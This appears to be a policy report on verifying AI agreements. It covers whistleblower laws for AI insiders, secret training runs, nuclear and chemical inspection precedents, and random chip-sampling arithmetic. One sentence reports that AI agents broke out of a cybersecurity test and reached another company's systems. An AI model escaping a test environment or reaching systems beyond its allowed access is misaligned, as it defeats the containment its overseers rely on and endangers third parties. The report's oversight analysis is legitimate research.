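The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects more people, including contractors and suppliers' staff, if they learn of a breach of EU law through their work. A technician whom a cooling company sends to a data centre could therefore qualify. If the employer penalises the technician after a report, it has to prove that it acted for another reason. The AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the Act itself. In late 2025 the EU also launched a secure tool for reporting concerns about AI. The tool is run by the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose models.

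The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report some kinds of hidden training. The AI Act requires developers to notify the Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so an engineer could report that her employer had concealed such a run. But the Act regulates models that companies offer in the EU, and a company that used its secret model only inside an American laboratory might not break it. National courts in Europe enforce the directive, so it would be of little help to an engineer dismissed in San Francisco.

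### Dangers that are not yet illegal

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, which leaves a gap where technology develops faster than legislation. Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose internal tests show that its new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company releases the model with safeguards that its staff think are easy to bypass, and it misrepresents the test results. It is highly uncertain whether this would be illegal, so an employee who told the government in confidence might have no remedy if the company fired her.

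In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues find it unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who saw the danger beforehand and warned a government body.

Insiders can try to present a danger as a violation of an existing law. According to Wilson and colleagues, the OpenAI complaint treated failure to meet public safety commitments as a way of misleading investors. A developer that had made no commitments could take the same risks and leave its staff with nothing to report, so the law would give companies a reason to promise less.

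Rules on compute would have a similar gap. Suppose a law requires developers to declare training runs above 10^25 FLOP, and a developer plans a series of runs just below the limit, each continuing from the last. If the law doesn't clearly count the runs together, an engineer who reports the plan can't be sure she is reporting a violation, even though the series may be as dangerous as a single declared run.

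The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would partly fill this gap by protecting people who report a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. That phrase comes from the law that protects federal employees, so courts have had decades to interpret it. The Act would probably not protect someone who reported a speculative fear about the distant future.

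Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, object to the bill's wording on an appropriate response. They argue that an employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and that the company could cite any token measure in its defence. The bill reduces this problem by protecting people who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation, even if they turn out to be wrong. But the employee would still need grounds for believing the response was inadequate, and those are hard to find if managers have told her nothing about it.

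A bounty would need a federal duty to declare compute. That duty would also give people who report a hidden cluster better protection than the danger clause does, because an insider who knew only the number of chips would be reporting a breach of federal law.

### What the federal bill would change

The bill is well suited to the problem of stolen model weights because it would protect people who report security failures even if no theft has happened yet. A security engineer could warn the government about an unguarded copy of the weights without having to show that her employer had broken a law. She could not waive this right by contract, and her employer could not force her into private arbitration before she sought relief.

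If an employer retaliated against a whistleblower, she could complain to the Secretary of Labor. After 180 days without a final decision, she could take the case to federal court and ask for a jury. If she won, the employer would have to reinstate her, pay twice her lost wages with interest, and compensate her for other losses, including legal fees.

Even doubled, back pay may fall far short of the $5 million the engineer has at stake. Gitau and colleagues report that the median engineer at Anthropic receives about $557,000 a year, of which 44–57% is equity. Two years of back pay, doubled, would come to $1.0–1.2 million if a court counted only cash, or about $2.2 million if it included equity. Courts have not settled how to treat shares that an employee would have earned had she stayed, so Gitau and colleagues want the bill to include them explicitly. They think the bill probably already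 allows her to reclaim vested shares, which would matter more to her.

Whistleblowers may also have only 90 days to act under the bill. An employee must complain to the Secretary of Labor before suing, and the bill takes the rules for that complaint from an aviation law that, as Wilson and colleagues explain, gives people 90 days to file. Legal 500 describes the bill as giving whistleblowers six years to file a claim, but that limit applies to the lawsuit. Unless Congress changes the text, someone who waits six months to find a lawyer may lose her case because she filed the complaint too late.

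Delays under the aviation law show why the right to go to court matters. John Barnett, who raised safety concerns at Boeing, waited nearly four years for the Labor Department to finish investigating his complaint, and the case was still unresolved when he died three years later. An AI engineer couldn't count on shares or a reward to support her through a similar wait. The option to sue after 180 days would spare her the wait for the investigation to finish, but the trial could still be slow.

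Proving retaliation is another obstacle. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she had objected to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Under the bill, an employee in such a dispute would have to show only that her report contributed to the dismissal, and the employer would then have to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. Gitau and colleagues would go further and presume retaliation if the employer acted against an employee within 90 days of a report. That would help honest informants, but it would also give someone who expects to be dismissed for poor work a reason to file a report first.

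Two groups of likely witnesses would remain exposed. Many AI workers are in the United States on visas that depend on their employer, so losing their job could also mean leaving the country. Gitau and colleagues recommend letting them stay and work while a complaint is pending. The other group is outside researchers who test a developer's models but aren't its employees. They may discover that the developer understated a model's abilities to a regulator, but the bill doesn't clearly protect them from retaliation.

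Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu sponsored a House version. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups wrote to the responsible Senate committee in support. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. The bill was still pending in November.

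Like the chip-smuggling bill, it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Democrats will then control both chambers, as Lau and colleagues report, but the bill's bipartisan support gives it a reasonable chance of being reintroduced. Whether it passes may also affect California. The Great American AI Act, a broad draft from June 2026, includes its own whistleblower protections. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the act's sponsors have since split it into separate bills, which together would move state laws on frontier AI safety to the federal level. A weak federal replacement could leave some Californian staff with less protection than SB 53 gives them now.

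### Trade secrets and internal channels

Companies worry that stronger protection would make them unmanageable. Transformer reports that executives fear staff could release trade secrets and claim to be whistleblowing. People at AI developers disagree about safety every day, and a single employee may have access to training methods worth billions of dollars to a competitor. Bullock and Arnold accept that too broad a law could let a disgruntled employee take such secrets without punishment.

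Confidential reporting to a regulator answers much of this objection. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, people may disclose a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or government official to report a suspected violation, but they may not give it to a competitor or a newspaper. The informant may not need to reveal a trade secret. Wilson and colleagues point out that the finding of a safety test can be separate from the method behind it. An engineer can also tell the verifier where an undeclared cluster is without describing a model's design.

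Government recipients differ in how well they keep secrets. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect a report to any member of Congress, but few congressional offices can protect technical documents as well as an intelligence agency can. A regulator that collects descriptions of developers' security flaws also becomes a valuable target for hackers. An AI office could reduce both risks by accepting a short first report and asking for sensitive evidence only when it had a secure way to receive it.

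Confidentiality also has a drawback for the informant, because the public never learns of the danger if the regulator does nothing. The EU directive therefore protects people who go public after the authorities fail to act in time, or when the danger is imminent. Gitau and colleagues recommend similar exceptions for the American bill, but not for classified information. The companies' objection is much stronger against public disclosure, because nobody can withdraw a secret after publication. For hidden compute, a second official channel would be safer, such as an inspector general who can investigate why the first office ignored a tip.

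Companies can also give staff reasons to report internally first. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit contracts. Transformer calls the policy quite general, with few specific guarantees for people who use it. Reports go through OpenAI's legal team, which would also have to defend the company in any dispute that followed. Wilson and colleagues note that OpenAI says it doesn't "prohibit" disclosures to law enforcement. This wording may not amount to a promise not to punish people who make them, and it doesn't appear to cover disclosures to Congress.

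When Transformer wrote in late 2025, OpenAI was the only major AI company with a public whistleblowing policy, and Anthropic was about to publish one. Alphabet and Meta did not answer questions about whether they would follow. Karl Koch, founder of the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports AI insiders, wants companies to publish how many reports they receive and what happens to them, which OpenAI had not committed to doing. Such figures would help staff judge whether a reporting channel works, though a company could improve its numbers by discouraging reports or classifying them as something else.

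SB 53 requires the largest developers to offer an anonymous internal channel for reports. But if the chief executive ordered a concealment and only 11 people know about it, even an anonymous report may reveal who objects.

### When the government helps to conceal

All of these laws depend on the government wanting to hear from the informant. If the government is helping to hide the violation, its courts won't protect her and its security services may read her messages. Even under an honest government, she may have no legal protection if she reports to an international verifier. The American bill mentions regulators, law enforcement and Congress but no international body, so an engineer who told foreign inspectors about a cluster in Texas might be unprotected and could be prosecuted. States that joined an AI agreement would first have to make such reports legal at home.

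Baker and colleagues look for ways that employees could report to a verifier while under surveillance. An encrypted website works poorly if the government controls employees' phones, because visiting it may be enough to attract suspicion. Regular private meetings with the verifier avoid this problem if everyone who might know something has to attend, because the government then learns nothing from who attends. The meetings should also be the same length, so that a guard outside couldn't pick out someone who stayed longer.

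Baker and colleagues also propose interviews on neutral ground, where the suspected government would find it harder to eavesdrop and the employee could ask for refuge. Interviewing abroad doesn't protect relatives who stay behind, and the government may coach employees before they leave or send only those it trusts. The verifier would therefore need to choose whom to interview, using payroll and access records it had checked independently.

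How many people it interviews matters a great deal. Suppose that 11 employees of a company with 1,254 staff know about a hidden training run, and that each would admit it with a probability of 10% if asked in private. If the verifier interviews everyone, the chance of at least one admission is

1 − (1 − 0.1)^11 ≈ 69%.

If the verifier interviews a random tenth of the staff, the chance falls to about 10%. Interviewing everyone would be expensive, but it could focus on people with access to the data centres. These figures also assume that the 11 decide independently, which is least likely when the state has threatened them all.

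Weapons inspections in Iraq are a discouraging precedent. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to interview Iraqis without officials present and to take them and their families abroad. The following March, Hans Blix, who led one of the two inspection bodies, told the Council that his team had asked 38 people for private interviews and 10 had accepted its terms. The invasion began before the inspectors had taken anyone out of the country. Iraq turned out to have no stockpiles of banned weapons, so refusing to talk was poor evidence of guilt.

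The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligent AI, includes clauses on retaliation and asylum. A ban on retaliation depends mainly on the informant's own government, and a government that ordered the concealment is the party least likely to honour the ban. The ban may still be useful against a company that acts alone, or as grounds for accusing a government that arrests a witness. Asylum depends on the country that receives the informant, which has good reason to keep its promise if it wants others to come forward.

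However, an asylum clause doesn't help the engineer leave her country. She may have no passport, and asking to travel with her whole family could expose her. Interviews abroad would solve part of this problem if the agreement let close relatives travel too, as the Security Council's terms for Iraq did. A government planning to cheat would probably resist that condition during negotiations.

No AI agreement has yet used any of these measures. Confidential reporting and bans on retaliation have a long history within countries, but regular private meetings with AI staff are untested, and so is promising AI engineers asylum as part of a verification system.

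The prospect of asylum can also lead people to invent stories. An Iraqi engineer who had sought asylum in Germany described mobile biological weapons laboratories that didn't exist, and the US government used his account to argue for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An AI verifier could offer an informant temporary refuge while it checked her claims, without making her right to stay depend on whether they led to a penalty. If she reported a hidden data centre, the most direct check would be to visit the address before the operator could move the chips.

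## Short-notice inspection under nuclear and chemical weapons treaties

For decades, international inspectors have tried to reach nuclear and chemical sites before anyone could remove the evidence. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites under agreements with individual states. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. Until recently, the United States and Russia had the right to inspect each other's nuclear forces under New START, a 2010 treaty that limited their long-range weapons.

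States usually get some warning under all of these arrangements:

| Visit | Warning | Where inspectors may go |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA routine inspection | 24 hours or a week | Agreed points at declared sites |
| IAEA unannounced inspection | None | Agreed points at declared sites |
| IAEA special inspection | Depends on talks with the state | Places outside the usual limits |
| IAEA complementary access | 24 hours, or two at a site inspectors are already visiting | More declared places and some undeclared ones |
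| Chemical challenge inspection | At least 12 hours before inspectors reach the country | Any place in the country |
| New START inspection | At least 32 hours before inspectors reach the country | Declared bases and other weapons sites |

### Routine, unannounced and special inspections

States that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA inspections. Their agreements follow a model text, INFCIRC/153, in which the IAEA gives its objective as the timely detection of diverted nuclear material and "deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection". Inspections are therefore meant to raise the detection probability p and to catch violators before they have built a weapon.

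Most visits are routine inspections. Inspectors compare a plant's records with the state's reports, measure the nuclear material and look for the causes of any gap. They may enter only "strategic points", which the IAEA and the state have agreed in advance. The IAEA's safeguards glossary puts the minimum notice at 24 hours for plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and at a week for all others. Enrichment is the share of uranium-235, which is mostly below 5% in power reactor fuel and typically about 90% in weapons. The notice names the inspectors, the site and the dates, so a presentation by Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) describes the inspections as hardly "surprising".

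That criticism applies less to unannounced inspections. Paragraph 84 of the model agreement lets the IAEA carry out some routine inspections without notice, on the principle of random sampling. But the IAEA must take the operator's plans into account and, where practicable, tell the state in which general periods it expects to inspect. The state can also object to individual inspectors beforehand, and inspectors who live abroad may need a visa. When an inspector arrives in the country, the government can guess that she will visit a plant, though perhaps not which one.

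At plants that make reactor fuel, the IAEA has operators commit to their figures before they know whether anyone will check them. The operator regularly enters its receipts, stocks and shipments in a secure electronic mailbox, and inspectors arrive at short notice on random dates to check the entries. The IAEA's design guidance for enrichment plants describes a similar arrangement for cylinders of uranium. The operator generally reports a cylinder within a day of filling or disconnecting it, cannot withdraw the entry, and keeps the cylinder in an agreed place for an agreed time in case inspectors select it.

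Two plants could still deceive inspectors by lending each other material, so that the IAEA counts it twice. The IAEA can prevent this by inspecting both plants at about the same time. A verifier counting AI chips might need to do the same if an operator could move racks between its data centres.

The IAEA can call for a special inspection if it finds a state's information inadequate. This can take inspectors beyond the strategic points and even to undeclared sites, but the IAEA must consult the state first. If they disagree, the question goes to the IAEA's Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. The board can call on the state to act without delay, but inspectors cannot force their way in.

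The IAEA seldom uses its power to demand a special inspection. In 2007 Israel bombed a building in Syria that the IAEA later judged very likely to have been a nuclear reactor. Syria let inspectors visit the site once, in 2008, and refused further access. Olli Heinonen, who had recently stepped down as head of the IAEA's inspections department, argued in *The Case for an Immediate IAEA Special Inspection in Syria* (2010) that the agency's reluctance to demand one called its authority and credibility into question. The IAEA never demanded one, although its board found in 2011 that Syria had broken its safeguards agreement.

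### Unannounced access to enrichment plants

A gas centrifuge plant enriches uranium by passing it as a gas through chains of spinning machines called cascades. A plant built to make reactor fuel can also make weapons-grade uranium if the operator reconnects the cascades or feeds enriched gas through them again. Enriching uranium to 5% takes most of the work needed to reach 90%. Under the ordinary rules, the operator of a plant that stays below 5% gets a week's notice of a routine inspection, which might be long enough to restore the declared pipework and remove the illegal product.

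Operators had good reason to keep inspectors out of the cascade halls, because centrifuge designs are valuable commercial secrets and would help other countries make a bomb. In the early 1980s, a group of countries with centrifuge technology agreed with the inspectors on a compromise called limited-frequency unannounced access. Inspectors may enter the cascade halls only a limited number of times a year, but at short notice, typically within two hours of asking. The visits are meant to detect whether one "significant quantity" of uranium, roughly enough for a bomb, has been diverted or enriched beyond the declared level.

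Inside the halls, inspectors may look at the equipment, measure radiation, take samples and attach seals that reveal tampering. They also wipe surfaces to collect microscopic traces of uranium. They can check for highly enriched uranium by measuring the pipes that carry gas out of a cascade. According to the IAEA's design guidance, inspectors need to trace each pipe from the measurement point back to the cascade. Otherwise, an operator could show them a pipe that carries only reactor-grade gas.

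The compromise lets inspectors learn how far a plant has enriched its uranium without learning how its centrifuges work, which protects the operator. It does little to help inspectors find a second plant that the state hasn't declared.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq showed the weakness of inspecting only declared facilities. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found an extensive secret nuclear weapons programme. Annual IAEA inspections of Iraq's declared facilities had almost entirely missed it, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017). Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad that inspectors visited regularly, but in buildings they had no right to enter. Arriving without notice would hardly have helped, because inspectors would still have gone only to the declared buildings.

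The UN Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq much wider powers after the Gulf War. In June 1991 a team arrived at a military site near Fallujah as trucks were leaving with equipment for enriching uranium. If the team had arrived a few hours later, it might have found the site empty. Iraqi guards fired warning shots, but the inspectors photographed the trucks, and in early July Iraq admitted to the enrichment work.

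In 1997 IAEA member states adopted the Model Additional Protocol, which a state can choose to add to its safeguards agreement. According to an IAEA fact sheet, 141 states had a protocol in force in March 2023. These states declare more of their nuclear activities, including research, uranium mines and the manufacture of sensitive equipment, and allow inspectors complementary access to many places outside the strategic points.

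Inspectors must usually give 24 hours' notice for complementary access. If they are already visiting a site for an inspection or a design check, they can ask to see another part of it with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. They can therefore ask to see inside an unexplained building on the same day they notice it.

The IAEA must give this notice in writing, with its reasons, and may not use complementary access to check everything a state has declared. It can also ask to visit undeclared places, with at least 24 hours' notice according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. If the state cannot let inspectors in, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them in other ways, such as by giving access to adjacent land.

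A state can also ask for managed access, which lets it restrict inspections to protect commercial secrets or information that would help others build weapons. But the restrictions must not prevent inspectors from establishing that the site has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

A company may learn of an inspection soon after its government does. The U.S. Code requires the government to notify a site's owner or operator in writing as soon as possible after the IAEA requests complementary access. If an AI agreement had the same rule, a developer would get most of the warning its government received, even if the government did not want to help it cheat.

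After Iraq, the IAEA also began to judge a state's nuclear programme as a whole. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, explains that analysts evaluate each state roughly once a year, using three streams of information:

- what the state reports, whether voluntarily or because it must;
- what inspectors measure and observe;
- other information, such as news reports, scientific papers and tips from other states.

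IAEA analysts look for contradictions between a state's declarations and public sources. For example, a state might declare no work on centrifuges while a trade journal reports that one of its companies is buying specialised centrifuge parts. This wouldn't prove a violation, but it could give the IAEA a reason to request complementary access to the company's workshop. To help find such contradictions, the IAEA runs a database that collects public material twice a day and automatically ranks it by relevance. Each analyst spends between five minutes and an hour a day checking the entries for the countries they cover.

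### North Korea's false declaration

North Korea was an early test of the IAEA's more suspicious approach. In 1992 it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples from the plant and its waste. One form of plutonium slowly decays into the element americium, so they could use the amount of americium in a sample to work out when the plutonium had been separated. They found evidence of at least three operations, in 1989, 1990 and 1991, which meant that North Korea had probably made more plutonium than it admitted.

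US satellite images showed two North Korean sites that appeared to store undeclared nuclear waste. In February 1993 the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, requested a special inspection of both. North Korea refused and announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's board referred the case to the UN Security Council on 1 April. North Korea later suspended its withdrawal and agreed to freeze its plutonium production, but it left the treaty in 2003 and tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

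The inspectors exposed North Korea's false declaration within months of their first visit. The deterrence condition, p × F > G, still failed, evidently because North Korea valued its programme more than it feared the penalty. Better inspections could not have changed that, but the actual inspections gave other governments more than a decade to respond before the first test.

### Iran's inspections before and after the bombing

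Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, but inspectors could still visit its declared enrichment plants under the standard agreement. In January 2023 they made a surprise visit to the Fordow plant and found modifications that Iran should have reported, according to BNN Bloomberg (2023). The Arms Control Association's *Iran Agrees to Increase Nuclear Transparency* reports that Iran was operating two cascades in an arrangement significantly different from the one it had declared. The next day inspectors took samples containing traces of uranium enriched to 84%, above the declared limit of 60%. Iran blamed unintended fluctuations in the enrichment process.

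The visit is good evidence that an unannounced inspection can expose a change at a declared plant, but Iran kept enriching uranium. *Iran Accepts Tougher Oversight at Fordow Enrichment Plant, IAEA Reports* (Murphy, 2024) reported in December 2024 that Iran was increasing Fordow's output of uranium enriched to 60% from 5–7 kg a month to at least 35 kg. Iran agreed at the same time to more frequent and intensive safeguards there. Inspectors could then monitor the growing stockpile more closely, but they had no power to stop its growth.

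Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. As of 19 November 2026, Iran had not let inspectors back into the bombed sites (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*), but it had allowed some visits elsewhere. The IAEA inspected the Bushehr nuclear power plant twice in August 2025 (IAEA, 2025), and Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports another visit there in September 2026. Because Bushehr is a power station, inspectors cannot learn there what happened to the enriched uranium.

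Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo in September 2025 on restoring inspectors' access, but on 20 November Iran told the agency that it regarded the agreement as terminated (IAEA, 2026). In a new war that began on 28 February 2026, attackers again struck nuclear facilities.

Inspectors have therefore lost track of Iran's most sensitive material. The IAEA estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. By the IAEA's measure, about 42 kg of this is theoretically enough for one bomb if Iran enriches it further, so the stockpile could supply about ten. Nobody outside Iran has verified since then how much remains or where it is.

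Inspectors have never visited Iran's fourth declared enrichment plant, at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran must allow inspections, points at Isfahan* (February 2026). Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025 and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began first. Libnanews reports that the IAEA still doesn't know the plant's exact location. This is a serious failure of verification, but it isn't evidence that Iran has diverted uranium to a weapon.

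Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, insists that access is Iran's "legal obligation" (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). In November the IAEA asked Iran to take at least "incremental steps" (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the disruption reverses cause and effect. Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV, presents this as a reason to refuse unlimited inspections while the threat of attack continues (*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

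The IAEA (2026) has offered to take Iran's security concerns into account within the terms of the existing agreement. Whatever Iran's motives, these concerns are an obstacle to verification, because a state that tells inspectors exactly where its facilities are may also be revealing targets to its enemies. Governments may have the same concern about data centres that matter to their armed forces.

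### Challenge inspections of chemical sites

Any party to the Chemical Weapons Convention can request a challenge inspection of any place in another party's territory. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies calls this right a key element of the convention's verification system. The accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 members, or 31, vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the convention.

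The convention sets the following deadlines:

- The OPCW informs the accused state at least 12 hours before inspectors reach the country.
- Within 12 hours of their arrival, the state starts recording all vehicles that leave the site.
- Within 36 hours of their arrival, the state brings them to the edge of the site.
- Within 108 hours of their arrival, the state gives them access to the site.
- The inspection then lasts no more than 84 hours, unless the state agrees to extend it.

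A state that got the minimum 12 hours' warning and used all 108 hours allowed after that could keep inspectors out for 120 hours, or five days. For the first 24 of those hours, vehicles could leave unrecorded. Traces of a chemical weapon may remain in pipes or soil after five days, so inspectors could still find evidence. A cluster of AI chips leaves no comparable residue, and the operator could load a small cluster onto trucks in much less time.

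Much of the delay gives the two sides time to agree on the site's boundary and on managed access. Under managed access, the state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking for substances relevant to the convention. It can also let inspectors choose a random sample of rooms to enter. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to offer another way to settle the suspicion.

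These rules would need to change before a verifier could use them for AI. Logging off the computers in a chemical plant protects secrets that have little to do with the chemicals, but logging off the computers in a data centre could hide the only evidence of a violation.

### Why no state has requested one

No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, even though international investigators found that Syria used chemical weapons several times after it joined in 2013.

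One reason is that a member state has to make the accusation. FDD (2021), a Washington think tank, points out that the OPCW cannot itself request access to a suspect site. The accusing state enters a diplomatic dispute and may face a challenge in return. It may also have to reveal intelligence to show inspectors where to look. If they find nothing, perhaps because the accused state used the five days to clean up, that state can claim the inspectors have cleared it.

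Another explanation, from Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, is that states don't use the right when the violator has a great power as its patron. The voting rules suggest that such a patron matters mostly after the inspection. Russia alone could not have blocked an inspection of Syria, but it could have vetoed any punishment in the UN Security Council. FDD adds that Moscow has pressed some states over important OPCW votes, delaying the organisation's work but not halting it. A government that expects no penalty even if inspectors prove its case has little reason to accept the diplomatic consequences of requesting an inspection.

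In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France fired missiles at Syrian sites that they linked to chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) discusses a question from Paul Walker of the environmental group Green Cross, who asked why the United States didn't request an inspection of the sites first if it knew enough to choose them as targets. The United States may have wanted to punish Syria quickly, which an inspection could not do. But the US Defense Department acknowledged that Syria probably still had some ability to carry out chemical attacks after the strike.

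States also had less confrontational options than a challenge inspection. The OPCW sent fact-finding missions to Syria, and the Security Council set up a joint investigation with the OPCW to identify the attackers. These helped establish what had happened, but only after attacks had killed people, whereas a challenge inspection could in principle have found the weapons before they were used.

Each year without a request for a challenge inspection probably makes an eventual request seem more hostile. The Arms Control Association (2021) has therefore urged governments to set a precedent. It might be easier to start with a minor suspicion about a friendly state, so that the first challenge doesn't look like a step towards war.

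### Inspection quotas between the United States and Russia

New START let each side conduct up to 18 inspections a year without making an accusation or giving a reason. Up to ten could be at bases with deployed missiles, submarines or bombers, and up to eight at places such as storage sites that held only non-deployed weapons. Russia had about 35 sites open to inspection when the treaty began, so the United States could visit each one about once every two years on average.

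Much of the surprise came from the choice of site. The inspecting side gave at least 32 hours' notice that a team was coming, but named the site only after the team had landed. The host then had to restrict the movement of weapons there. At a missile base, inspectors could choose one missile and count its warheads, which the host could cover to hide their design. A host that had put extra warheads on some missiles could not know in advance which base to remove them from.

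These inspections checked declarations about known bases, so they were of little use for finding secret ones. Each side relied on its own satellites and spies to do that. One advantage of the quota was that using it was normal. The two countries carried out 328 inspections between them before the COVID-19 pandemic halted the visits in March 2020.

The inspections never resumed. Russia refused to restart them in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine. New START expired on 5 February 2026, ending the formal right to inspect. Quotas had made inspections routine for a decade, but they did not ensure that inspections would continue after relations broke down.

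### What the treaty record offers an AI agreement

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that the strongest widely used nuclear verification systems, including New START and IAEA safeguards with an Additional Protocol, have had no known major failure. They faced at most a few known attempts at serious violations and detected all of them. Weaker systems repeatedly missed undeclared nuclear sites, but the weapons programmes behind those sites were exposed by other means or abandoned before they produced a bomb.

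This finding covers only known violations, so any that went undetected would not appear in the record. States that accept strong verification may also be less inclined to cheat. Iran had already stopped applying its Additional Protocol, so its case does not contradict the finding, but it shows that a state can stop accepting such verification when it wants to.

Baker also observes that the strongest systems all grew out of weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union first accepted on-site inspections for medium-range missiles and later extended them to the long-range missiles that mattered more to them. An AI agreement might begin with inspections of a few declared data centres, if the parties could expand them without negotiating a new treaty.

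Andersson Sundén and colleagues analysed a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University that records 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They found that treaties between two countries use inspectors from the other party 95% of the time. Treaties with more members use inspectors from an international organisation 47.4% of the time, compared with 4.9% for two-party treaties. These organisations also use remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensors, eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other.

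Two-party treaties rely more on satellites and other national intelligence tools. All ten clauses that forbid interfering with these tools, and all seven that forbid concealment from them, come from two-party treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would like a wider AI treaty to protect this kind of monitoring too, for example when a state tracks another's chips or electricity use.

The analysis came out of a two-day research event in April 2026, and some of its figures rest on few mechanisms. The 4.9% figure represents at most four of the 99. The database also records which provisions negotiators wrote into treaties, not whether they worked. If international organisations use more cameras, for instance, that may be because states trust them with cameras, and it doesn't prove that cameras catch more violations.

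For AI, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation that would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud computing. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely and others after an anomaly or a request from a member state. A sufficiently suspicious anomaly would also trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so no government would have to make an accusation. This would remove the main reason the chemical convention's challenge inspections have gone unused. But harmless anomalies are common in computing, as the earlier example of 10.8 million unaccounted chip-hours showed. If the trigger were too sensitive, inspectors would spend most of their time at innocent sites. If members could vote to adjust it, political interests would again influence when challenge inspections happen.

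Andersson Sundén and colleagues also identify three differences between AI and the weapons that earlier treaties covered. The most basic is dual use. They point out that sarin, a nerve agent, has no civilian use, while the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. An AI inspector may therefore have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, which is harder than testing for a banned substance. The contrast with nuclear inspection is weaker, because enriched uranium also has peaceful and military uses, and the IAEA deals with this by measuring quantities. AI inspectors could do something similar under a rule that limits the number of chips or the size of a training run, but not under a rule against dangerous capabilities.

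Pay is another difference. IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000–130,000 a year, while senior machine-learning engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000–3 million. An inspector with the right skills could more than triple her salary by moving to a company she had inspected, and the prospect of such a job might make her reluctant to offend the company. The OPCW makes staffing harder by limiting most employees to seven years. A verifier could reduce the cost by hiring ordinary data-centre technicians to count chips and check seals, and a few expensive specialists to examine what the chips were doing.

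Finally, AI changes much faster than chemical weapons do. The chemical inspection procedures of 1997 still largely work because the weapons have changed little, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities evolve in cycles of 6 to 24 months. A treaty that fixed its technical procedures in the main text would soon need amendments, which every party might have to ratify. INFCIRC/153 is more flexible because it lets inspectors use any objective method that has proved technically feasible. Negotiators could give AI inspectors a similar clause, but a state with secrets to protect would want to know in advance what new methods it might have to accept.

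## How random sampling and surprise raise the chance of detection

Inspectors can't check every AI chip or stay at every site all year. If they choose chips and dates at random, a fairly small number of checks can still give a high chance of catching a large violation, because the developer doesn't know in advance which chips or days they will check.

### Checking a random sample of chips

Suppose that a fraction f of a developer's declared chips is missing, perhaps because the developer has moved them to a hidden site. An inspector picks a serial number at random and asks to see that chip. By the same reasoning as for the number of employees who know a secret, the chance that n such checks find at least one gap is about

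1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 1,000 of 100,000 declared chips (1%) are missing, 300 random checks give a 95% chance of detection. If only 100 (0.1%) are missing, the same number of checks gives a 26% chance, and the inspector needs about 3,000 checks to reach 95%.

| Chance of detection | Checks if 1% are missing | Checks if 0.1% are missing |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23 | 224 |
| 50% | 69 | 693 |
| 90% | 230 | 2,302 |
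| 95% | 299 | 2,995 |

The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) lists 20%, 50% and 90% as common low, medium and high verification levels. Moving from medium to high requires more than three times as many checks.

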